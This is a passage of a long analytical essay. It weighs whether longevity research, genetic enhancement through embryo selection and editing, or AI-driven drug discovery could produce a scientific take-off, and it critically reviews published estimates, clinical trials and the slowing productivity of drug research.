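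Even if damage is the cause, it may not build up at the steady rate that de Grey assumes. *Foundations of Gerophysics*, a 2026 conference report, describes a model by Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute of Science in which the units that produce damage accumulate with age, while the body's ability to remove damage reaches a limit. This model also reproduces the exponential rise in death rates, so Phoenix and de Grey's close fit does not show that they had the right mechanism. If a therapy removed the damage but left the units that produce it, damage would return faster in an 80-year-old than in a 40-year-old, and each treatment would help for less time than the one before.

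De Grey and his critics also disagree about how much evidence he should have to provide. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025), in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, compare his programme, SENS, with the Hallmarks of Aging, a widely cited list of the processes behind ageing. A process qualifies as a hallmark if it appears in normal ageing, making it worse speeds up ageing, and reducing it slows ageing. The two lists overlap heavily, so de Grey's categories are no longer eccentric. But hallmarks researchers mostly aim for more years of good health, and are more cautious about unproven treatments than SENS supporters, who tend to blame the limited evidence on a lack of funding.

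De Grey answers that engineers do not need a complete theory before they start. His 2025 talk *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* has the subtitle "We Don't Need No Stinkin' Theories". In the title of an earlier reply, *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (de Grey, 2006), he defends the modest position that a small chance of success can justify research. That position does not justify confidence that the research will succeed.

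De Grey's case for steady progress after the first success relies on the history of aviation. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the first powered flight, the first jet airliner followed 22 years later, and Concorde came 20 years after that. He concludes that inventors struggle to predict a breakthrough but can predict improvements to it fairly well. However, airliners stopped getting faster after Concorde, and no supersonic passenger service has replaced it since it retired in 2003. De Grey blames fading public and commercial pressure. Patients whose lives depended on the next therapy would keep up the pressure, but researchers might run into a biological problem that more money could not solve quickly. By his own account, new kinds of damage would also appear in the oldest patients as they reached ages nobody has reached before.

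### What success would be worth

Ageing research would be extremely valuable even if it never reached escape velocity. In *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021), the economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the geneticist David Sinclair estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to people in the United States, and that ten years would be worth $367 trillion. The one-year figure is more than one and a half times the country's annual output at the time. They also found that slowing ageing could be worth more than eliminating any single disease, since people who escape one disease of old age remain exposed to the others.

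These sums measure what people would be willing to give up for longer and healthier lives, not income that anyone would receive. They are based on the value economists place on reducing the risk of death. Scott and his colleagues found that progress against ageing makes further progress more valuable, because extra years are worth more to people healthy enough to enjoy them. That would give society a reason to spend more on research, but it would not make researchers better at their work, which a take-off requires.

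De Grey also expected direct economic gains. He thought societies could stop paying retirement benefits because nobody would be frail, and could use the savings to help pay for wide access to the therapies. A change that large would fit the broad sense of singularity, even if growth never sped up.

Past gains in longevity show that welfare can rise greatly without faster economic growth. According to *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, the highest national life expectancy in the world rose by about three months a year for 150 years. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that the gains in the United States after 1970 had been worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly half of the country's output. Productivity grew more slowly over most of that period than in the decades before it.

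## The case for a take-off led by genetically enhanced people

Unlike longer life, genetic enhancement might make scientists better at their work, creating a feedback loop like the one Good described for machines. A reader commenting in *SRG 4*, an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), restates Good's argument with people in place of machines.

Other readers thought this version worked about as well as Good's original but saw two gaps. First, even a person of superhuman intelligence would lack the time to become an expert in every field. Second, a mind can far surpass others of its kind and still be unable to design a better mind. For example, a wasp that was better than all other wasps at everything still couldn't build a simple computer.

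Advocates also disagree about whom to enhance. Pearce expects adults to rewrite their own genes. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman start with embryos, so each improvement would take about twenty years to benefit research, because the children must first grow up.

### Adults who edit themselves

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that designer babies would raise intelligence too slowly to cause a take-off. He expects parents to choose genes for their children and intelligence to rise with each generation, but over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He writes that this would be a momentous change "but not a Biosingularity".

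Pearce's faster route is somatic editing, which changes the body cells of a living person. Children do not inherit the changes, but the person edited can benefit without waiting for a child to grow up. Pearce expects people to edit single genes first, then clusters of genes, and eventually hundreds of genes. They would use "narrow" AI, software that is good at particular tasks, to simulate a change before making it. Someone whose first edit improved her thinking could plan the next one better. Most participants would not need to understand DNA, just as most computer users do not need to read machine code. Pearce also imagines people growing new brain cells from stem cells and enlarging their skulls to make room for them.

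If this worked, each turn of the loop might take months or years instead of a human generation. But the evidence for it is thin. Pearce's main example is a 1999 experiment in which Joe Tsien's team gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied the experiment could add a second edit to dull the pain, but he admits that such complications would "soon snowball". The mice also carried the extra copies from the start of life, so the experiment provides little evidence about what editing would do for an adult.

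Raising intelligence by editing genes in an adult brain would be difficult. The editing molecules would have to reach a large share of the neurons, because neurons do not divide and a few edited cells cannot multiply and replace their neighbours. Many of the variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is growing, in which case changing them at 40 would be too late. Researchers have edited genes in the brains of living mice to treat inherited diseases, but that is far from raising an adult animal's intelligence by changing many genes at once.

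Pearce concedes that trials of genetic enhancement would take decades, because humans live so long, and that well-controlled trials may be impossible, because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. He doubts that ethics committees would approve most proposals, so he relies on "biohackers" who experiment on themselves. They might evade regulators, but they would still lack good controls. Someone who feels cleverer after forty simultaneous edits cannot tell which of them helped, or whether any did, so they have no good basis for choosing further edits.

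In 2012, Pearce predicted that by the end of the next decade, meaning 2029, personal genotyping and home gene-editing kits would cost a trivial amount, and every health-conscious person would know the outline of their own genome. The forecast is not yet due. Consumer DNA tests already cost about as much as a pair of shoes, and hobbyists can buy cheap gene-editing kits, though these edit bacteria rather than people.

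Pearce's scheme would also be a weak fallback if AI stalled. His biohackers need software that can predict what hundreds of genetic changes will do to a brain, and no existing program can do this. He also writes that smarter AI would give people more opportunities to improve themselves, and he expects humans and AI to merge to some extent.

### Choosing one embryo from ten

The reproductive route builds on the embryo testing that fertility clinics already do. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic can test the DNA in a few cells from each. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, clinics have screened embryos for single harmful mutations and for missing or extra chromosomes for more than two decades. Screening for a trait such as intelligence is newer because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. A polygenic score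 adds up those effects to give one prediction, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

The average gain in IQ points, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is

i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is IQ's standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. R² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the genetic score predicts. The formula halves R² because the embryos are siblings, and the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. The term i(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

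With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10% of the differences in IQ, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) also considered a best case in which geneticists know every additive effect, meaning every effect that simply adds to the others. If these account for half of the differences in IQ, the gain from ten embryos rises to about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone could have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, a period that ends in 2064.

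Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten multiplies the gain by only 1.6, and most patients can expect fewer than ten healthy embryos from a round of treatment. A more accurate polygenic score helps more, so most of the dispute is about R², the share of variation in the trait that the score explains.

### How well the scores work among siblings

R² has risen since 2014, when the reading guide to *Superintelligence* appeared and genetic data could predict only 1–2% of the differences in intelligence. About ten years later, the best genetic scores could predict up to 11% among unrelated people.

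But embryos from one couple are siblings, and a score can predict differences between families without predicting differences within them. If well-educated parents carry certain variants more often and also live near better schools, the variants' estimated effects in a score built from data on unrelated people will include some of the benefit of the schools. Siblings grow up with the same schools, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing among embryos.

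In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether the twin with the higher score also did better in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales, tested at various ages from 7 to 25. They found that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, whereas predictions of height and body mass lost much less power within families. Suppose a score that explains 11% of the variance among unrelated people loses half its power. Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then yield a gain of roughly three points if the correlation is halved, or four if the explained variance is halved.

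*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* reports a similar pattern in 4,968 British children whose parents' genes the researchers knew or could infer. Scores for cognition and for education had a direct effect on the child's IQ, but a weaker one than comparisons between unrelated children suggested. A third score, for non-cognitive traits that help people at school, had no clear direct effect.

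The highest figures come from a company that sells the test. Its researchers compared 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found that the score kept 88% of its predictive strength within families. They then corrected for noise in the short British test. With that correction and a smaller American sample included, the score predicts about 20% of the differences in underlying ability, which gives about 7 points from ten embryos. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability and not about luck on a 13-question test. However, the company has kept the details of its algorithm secret. The journal's editors acknowledged that outsiders therefore cannot verify the claimed accuracy, and one reviewer recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed the details.

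Academic estimates of what is possible also vary. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, with wide uncertainty for any one child. It also found that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that no score built from common variants could predict more than about 14% of the variation in IQ, because sibling data put the total effect of those variants at that level. That limit implies a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. Gusev notes that a person's IQ score typically shifts by 8 points when they retake the test a month later. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), the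 independent writer Gwern Branwen used a limit of 33%, based on earlier data that did not separate siblings from strangers.

| Assumption about the score | R² | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public score that Gusev cites | 4.9% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Round figure used above | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Company's score, after correction | 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
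| Branwen's ceiling | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| All additive effects known | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The company's 20% is above Gusev's ceiling because it has been corrected for noisy tests and his ceiling has not. Before that correction, the company's result was about 13%, just below the ceiling. If the tests behind his estimate were equally noisy, the same correction would raise his ceiling to about 23%. The company's score would then already be near the best that common variants allow, and the remaining gains would have to come from rare variants.

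None of the gains in the table would come close to producing a new kind of mind. A gain of 5 or 7 points would be hard to notice in a single child. A take-off needs something that can build on its own results many times over.

### Many generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would do that by repeating the choice. Shulman described the modern version in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. The procedure runs as follows:

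1. Laboratory staff create embryos from several couples, score them and keep the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new generation.
4. They repeat the cycle as often as they like, and implant only an embryo from the last round.

A human generation takes 25 years or more. If a laboratory could complete a generation of selection in six months, it could complete ten in five years. This undermines Pearce's objection to the reproductive route, because his estimate of "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" assumes that each generation has to grow up and have children.

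In the best case of 11.5 points per round, ten rounds would add 115 points. The real total would be lower even with perfect knowledge, because the embryos would increasingly carry the same favourable variants, leaving less variation to select from in each round. Some supporters nevertheless extrapolate to IQs above 300. Such a number is probably meaningless, because IQ ranks people against one another. Even if the bell curve held that far out, fewer than one person in 100 trillion would have an IQ of 215, and only about 117 billion people have ever lived.

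The extrapolation also depends on the score, and there are several reasons to expect a score to fail for people so far outside the range of those used to build it.

Most polygenic scores add up the effects of individual variants and leave out their interactions. That works well enough in ordinary people, who carry a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants. Nobody has seen what happens when almost every variant is favourable.

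A score may also rely on markers that have no effect but usually sit near a variant that does. Each generation shuffles DNA, so after many rounds the marker and the variant can become separated, and the laboratory may end up selecting for the marker without the variant. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ also ranks first partly because of real advantages and partly because of errors in the score, and the errors contribute more as selection becomes more extreme.

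Gusev points to a large analysis in which the variants that raised IQ when children carried them tended to go with lower IQ in the children when their parents carried them. The correlation between the two effects was about −0.59. He suspects a hidden flaw in the data and does not claim that the genes really have opposite effects. Ten rounds of selection on a score that nobody fully understands could magnify the error from such a flaw much more than one round would.

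Animal breeding gives the best evidence that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed, and reported in 2014 that the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Breeders achieved this by adding up small genetic effects, as the formula assumes. However, they raised and measured every generation, so they could drop a line that did badly, and they still produced birds prone to leg and heart trouble. Iterated selection would skip those checks, so a mistake would first be noticed when a child became ill.

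A more cautious programme could stop after two or three rounds, wait for the children to grow up, and then correct the scores. That seems much safer, but it brings back the generation-long wait that the method was supposed to avoid.

### Editing embryos directly

Editing would change the variants in an embryo instead of relying on chance to combine them. Branwen's *Embryo Editing* (2016) lists some advantages over selection. A clinic needs only one embryo, and if that embryo fails to implant, the next can carry the same edits. With selection, if the best embryo is lost, the parents have to settle for one with a much lower score.

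Raising intelligence by gene editing is difficult because it would take many edits. The first common variants that geneticists reliably linked to cognitive test scores each changed the result by only about 0.3 IQ points per copy. A gain of 15 points would take about 50 edits of that size, and most variants have smaller effects. Each edit must also change a variant that itself affects the brain. Selection can work using a marker that has no effect of its own, because the useful variant is usually inherited with it, but editing only the marker achieves nothing.

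*Superintelligence* also discusses "spell-checking", in which an editor removes the rare, mildly harmful mutations that everyone carries. This could avoid some of the guesswork, because a mutation that breaks a gene is easier to recognise than a common variant that helps a little. Nobody knows how much intelligence the average person loses to such mutations.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for this research, compares the options in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*. He defines a "strong" method as one that could add 30 IQ points or greatly reduce the risk of several diseases, and thinks several such methods could plausibly become feasible within two decades. He argues that selection assembles long pieces of DNA that already work in living people, whereas editing can create combinations that have never undergone natural selection. But editing tools already exist, while every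 selection method stronger than choosing among ordinary embryos needs techniques that nobody has perfected.

Benson-Tilsen considers epigenomic correction, rather than the scores or the DNA itself, the bottleneck for the whole field. It means repairing the chemical marks that determine which of a cell's genes are active. Eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of these marks before they can produce a healthy baby, and cells grown in a laboratory often have the wrong pattern. Long periods in culture also let harmful mutations accumulate, including some that lead to cancer.

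He thinks that solving these problems would take much less than a Manhattan Project, but he admits that this judgement is weak. He is not a biologist, his estimates come from simplified simulations instead of real genomes, and he warns of his own "layman's optimism". His opinion is useful as an overview of the possible methods, but it is weak evidence about how soon any of them will work.

Some companies have begun anyway. At a 2025 conference on reproductive technology, Max Berry of Heritage Molecular presented a plan to make many edits in embryonic stem cells growing in a dish (Berry 2025, *Designer Babies*). He considers this more reliable than injecting editing molecules into a fertilised egg. His firm stands to gain from the method, and he has not produced a child or an animal with enhanced intelligence. Two better-known American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, also want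 to edit embryos, but both say their aim is to prevent disease.

The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) called for more basic research on controlling edits in fertilised eggs and detecting unwanted changes, at the intended site and elsewhere in the genome. Editing dozens or hundreds of sites makes both tasks harder. George Church's laboratory disabled 62 copies of a viral gene in pig cells in 2015, but the copies were nearly identical, so a couple of guide molecules could target them all. Editing for intelligence would need a different guide for almost every site.

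### How ready the technologies are

Besides a better polygenic score, creating an enhanced population large enough to change the pace of science would require a vast supply of eggs, somewhere for the embryos to grow, cheap and accurate sequencing, large genetic databases, and either repeated selection or reliable editing at many sites. Several of the necessary technologies are still missing, but the funding is conceivable. At $100,000 per child, about the cost of IVF with a surrogate mother in the United States, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million births, more than China now has in a year.

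Embryo sequencing is the closest to ready, and American companies already sell embryo scores for intelligence. The data on intelligence have lagged behind. The physicist Stephen Hsu once estimated that geneticists would need data from about a million people to work out the genetics of intelligence. Studies of years of schooling have passed that number, but the largest published study of intelligence itself covered about 270,000 people.

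In vitro gametogenesis, the production of eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, works in mice. In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan grew eggs from mouse skin cells entirely in the laboratory and obtained healthy pups, although only a small percentage of the embryos survived. In 2023, Hayashi's team produced mice with two genetic fathers. Japanese researchers can also turn human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm, but by the end of 2025 nobody had reported maturing them.

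In 2025, a group at Oregon Health & Science University tried another way of making eggs. They put the nucleus of a human skin cell into a donated egg and made the nucleus discard half its chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it could not supply the thousands needed for large-scale selection. Ordinary IVF doesn't use up one egg to make another, but the supply of eggs limits each couple to one modest round of selection.

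Artificial wombs are further away. In 2017, doctors in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. A team in Israel reported in 2021 that it had grown mouse embryos outside the body for about six days in the middle of gestation. Nobody has grown a mammal from fertilisation to birth outside a uterus. Surrogates could carry the pregnancies in a small programme, but hardly in one with ten million births a year.

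Even if development took only 15 to 30 years, the first enhanced children would need about 20 more to become scientists. A take-off by this route would therefore come in the second half of the century at the earliest.

### What higher intelligence would do for research

A small rise in the average can make extreme ability much more common. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child in a population gained 5 points, the number above 145 would nearly triple, and a gain of 11.5 points would multiply it by more than nine. But embryo selection requires IVF, which accounts for roughly one birth in 40 in the United States. If all those parents, and nobody else, chose embryos for intelligence and their children gained 5 points, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by less than 5%.

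Some evidence suggests that exceptionally able people contribute more. The reading guide to *Superintelligence* cites Robertson and colleagues, who found that differences in ability still predict careers within the top 1% of mathematically able students. This contradicts the common belief that intelligence stops mattering above a certain level. However, the finding is a correlation among existing people, who also differ in motivation and opportunity, and it does not extend to minds beyond the human range.

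Bostrom argued that a drug that made the world's ten million scientists 1% better at thinking would benefit science as much as adding 100,000 scientists. This assumes that 1% better thinking yields 1% more science. The true gain could be higher if only exceptional minds can solve the hardest problems, or lower if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments and funding. Even brilliant geneticists, for example, would still have to wait nine months for a baby to be born and many years for it to grow up.

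Large gains in IQ results during the twentieth century did not set off an intelligence explosion. Results rose by about 3 points per decade in many countries, a trend researchers call the Flynn effect. Over fifty years, that adds up to about 15 points, more than choosing the best of ten embryos could add even if genetic scores predicted IQ perfectly. The comparison is rough, because many psychologists think the rise partly reflects more schooling and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles, so it may overstate the change in underlying ability. That is also a reason to distrust test results as a measure of what enhanced people could discover.

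In a real take-off, each improvement would have to lead to another at least as large, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction implies. Embryo selection alone could not sustain this, because although enhanced geneticists could build better genetic scores, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would level off at about 11.5 IQ points once they knew every additive effect. Iterated selection or editing could go further, until people carried nearly all the favourable variants that already exist. Researchers would then have to invent new variants, which would require a detailed understanding of how genes affect brain development.

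At that point the biological route might turn into the artificial one. Scientists who understood the brain well enough to redesign it might also reproduce its methods in software, which they could copy and test far more quickly than children. Enhanced people would also choose what to work on, and many might prefer AI to genetics. *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this possibility when it discussed iterated selection. It described the method as one of very few that could raise human intelligence enough to improve the odds of safe AI, but left open whether it would improve or worsen them. A smarter population might handle AI more wisely, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner, because that work is easier to divide among many people than the work of making AI safe.

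## The case that AI will drive the biological advances

Wang's original scheme, de Grey's repairs and Pearce's gene editing all rely on people to do most of the research. Many AI researchers expect similar results, including cures for most diseases and much longer lives, but think AI systems will do the work. If they are right, a revolution in biology would be a consequence of AI take-off and could hardly come before it.

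### The compressed century

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, a former biophysicist who heads the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei's timeline starts when "powerful AI" exists. He uses the term for a system that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would analyse data, choose the experiments, direct laboratory robots or human staff, and invent new methods.

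His estimate of the speed-up rests on his view that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

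That evidence is suggestive at best. CRISPR looks overdue because we now know which of the many odd sequences in bacteria mattered. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may also owe some of their later successes to the money and staff that their first success brought.

Amodei accepts that cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data are scarce, living systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits slow the use of new treatments. He therefore predicts a tenfold speed-up and doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same limits would restrict how much that helps science. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader found him too cautious and saw no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best humans. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dario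 Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws would hold progress back more than Amodei believed.

The essay's boldest biological forecast is that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years, which might be enough to reach escape velocity. Amodei calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that much of that rise came from preventing early deaths. A second doubling would require slowing or reversing ageing itself. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, in which case the results would come between 2031 and 2036.

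Amodei has kept the forecast but now worries more about regulators. In 2024 he blamed much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically takes 7–8 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, simulated control groups, and substitute measures of ageing that give results before patients die. He also wrote that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two, which would move the start of his forecast period to about 2027 or 2028.

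*The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, mentions the same hopes but is mainly about the dangers of AI. By September he was calling for slower AI development, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If developers followed that advice, the compressed century would start later.

His argument also partly supports the biological camp, because AI can compress a century of progress only if human biologists would have made that progress anyway. By his reasoning, a world where AI stalled would still get most of these advances, perhaps by 2100. Biology could therefore serve as a fallback, though most people alive today would not live to benefit.

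### Simulating the experiments

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil treats biology as a branch of information technology and proposes replacing slow experiments with simulations. Computers already predict how some molecules fold and bind. He expects researchers to extend this work to models of cells, organs and eventually whole bodies, and then to test huge numbers of treatments on simulated patients in hours or days. Human trials would shrink and finally become unnecessary. Medicine would then improve as fast as computing does, which is the basis for his forecast of escape velocity by the early 2030s.

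Kurzweil often cites Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. The company settled on its design within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, then spent most of the year testing it. He concludes that better simulation could remove most of those months. However, Moderna could work so quickly because other scientists had spent years learning how to stabilise the spike protein in related viruses. The final trial of 30,000 volunteers also measured how well the vaccine protected people and what harm it did, which no computer could have determined.

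Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so, and that designing a drug could take months or even weeks instead of years. His nearer-term forecast for his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, has slipped. In January 2025 he hoped it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, but a year later he moved the target to the end of 2026.

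Nobody can simulate a human cell atom by atom. A cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, and such simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at a time. Simulating one day of the cell's life would therefore take nearly 10²⁰ steps. Even at only 100 operations per atom per step, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 27 billion years, or twice the age of the universe.

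Supporters answer that a useful model can leave out most of the detail, as weather forecasts do by not tracking every molecule of air. That is true, but meteorologists know the physical laws that govern air in bulk, and biologists have no equivalent laws for cells, so an AI would have to learn its simplifications from experimental data. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well several such models predict changes in a cell's gene activity when researchers alter one or two genes. None of the models beat very simple methods, such as adding up the separate effects of the two changes, and simulating a patient, as Kurzweil envisions, would be much harder.

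### Where the years go in drug development

Without simulated patients, a new treatment still has to pass through a series of slow stages. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated each stage's typical length and success rate. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what AI could save.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that advance | Time AI could save |
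|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule | 2.5 years | 60% | Most of it |
| Improving the molecule | 2 years | 85% | Much of it |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Some, if regulators accept predictions |
| Phase 1 trial: safety in a small group | 1.5 years | 54% | Little |
| Phase 2 trial: first evidence of benefit | 2.5 years | 34% | Some, by choosing patients better |
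| Phase 3 trial: large comparison | 2.5 years | 70% | Some, by using smaller control groups |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 years | 91% | Mainly the paperwork |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, and about one project in 24 ends with a drug on the market. A later study by the American trade group BIO, covering 2011 to 2020, found that the human stages took longer, at 10.5 years on average. Only 7.9% of the drugs that entered phase 1 won approval.

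Phase 2 trials eliminate the most drug candidates, often because the theory behind the drug was wrong. The molecule may do what its designers intended and still leave the disease unchanged. AI could prevent this kind of failure by explaining diseases better, but not by designing better molecules.

Suppose a 12-year programme spends four years on discovery and eight on safety tests, trials and review.

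| Scenario | Discovery | Everything after | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant discovery | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Discovery ten times faster, the rest twice as fast | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 times |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 10 times |

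Making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole programme by only 30%. If each programme had to wait for the results of the one before, researchers would complete two in 24 years at today's pace and nearly three at the faster pace. De Grey's plan works this way because each generation of repairs must deal with whatever the last one left behind.

Amodei answers this arithmetic by pointing out that Covid vaccines won approval in nine months. He thinks drugs that work extremely well could get from start to finish in about a year. That is close to the 1.2 years in the bottom row, so his tenfold speed-up of medicine depends on much shorter trials as well as brilliant discoveries. The vaccines are a favourable example because infections were so common in 2020 that the trials produced results within months. Trials of a drug for a slow disease take longer because researchers have to wait for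 the disease to progress.

AI could also increase the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. If it doubled the success rate in phase 2, companies would need to start trials of about six drugs instead of 13 for each approval. They could also run many more programmes at once if they found enough patients, doctors and money.

### Why better tools have not made drugs cheaper

The drug industry's research tools have improved dramatically before, with disappointing results. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that DNA sequencing, automated screening and computer-aided design became widespread or far cheaper between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold.

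In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues described this decline, in which the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years. They named it Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell had followed drug companies as a financial analyst, and in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* he contrasts the improving tools with the falling efficiency of research.

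His 2012 paper offered four main explanations. A new drug has to beat effective older drugs that are now cheap. Regulators become more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relax afterward. Companies tended to add staff and spending with little restraint, and they put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target. AI would do little about the first two problems, and a company that used it only to generate more candidates could repeat the last mistake on a larger scale.

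Scannell and Jim Bosley later calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in humans can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. AI could therefore help most by improving those predictions.

Whether Eroom's law still holds depends on the measure. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* cites an update by Scannell in which the decline in productivity continues, with approvals staying at around 50 a year. The blogger tlint101, in *Talking About Eroom's Law*, found a small recovery after 2012–2015, when the industry was getting about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the cost of bringing one late-stage drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. At that rate, costs double about every 13 years, which is slower than Eroom's law. Expected returns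 on research have recovered to 7.0% a year, but Deloitte finds they drop to 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs.

AI has not yet visibly changed these totals. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade and that success rates held steady, though he sees a "tantalizing benefit" among programmes that use AI. AI-designed candidates have not caused a surge in the number of drugs in development either. That number fell by 3.9% to 22,940 at the start of 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, partly because the firm that counts the drugs changed its methods.

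### AI-designed drugs in patients

Rentosertib is the leading test of whether AI can both choose a drug's target and design the drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks the protein. The company had a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, whereas the equivalent stages take more than four years in Paul's estimates.

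Insilico and its collaborators reported a phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging because patients' lungs normally only get worse with this disease. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, the trial was mainly meant to check safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. It would take a larger and longer trial to establish whether the drug extends patients' lives.

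Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Its designers used software that combines molecular physics with machine learning, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported success in two phase 3 trials. The target was already well known, so the software contributed a better molecule rather than a new theory of the disease. In May 2025 Recursion, another company known for AI, dropped its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

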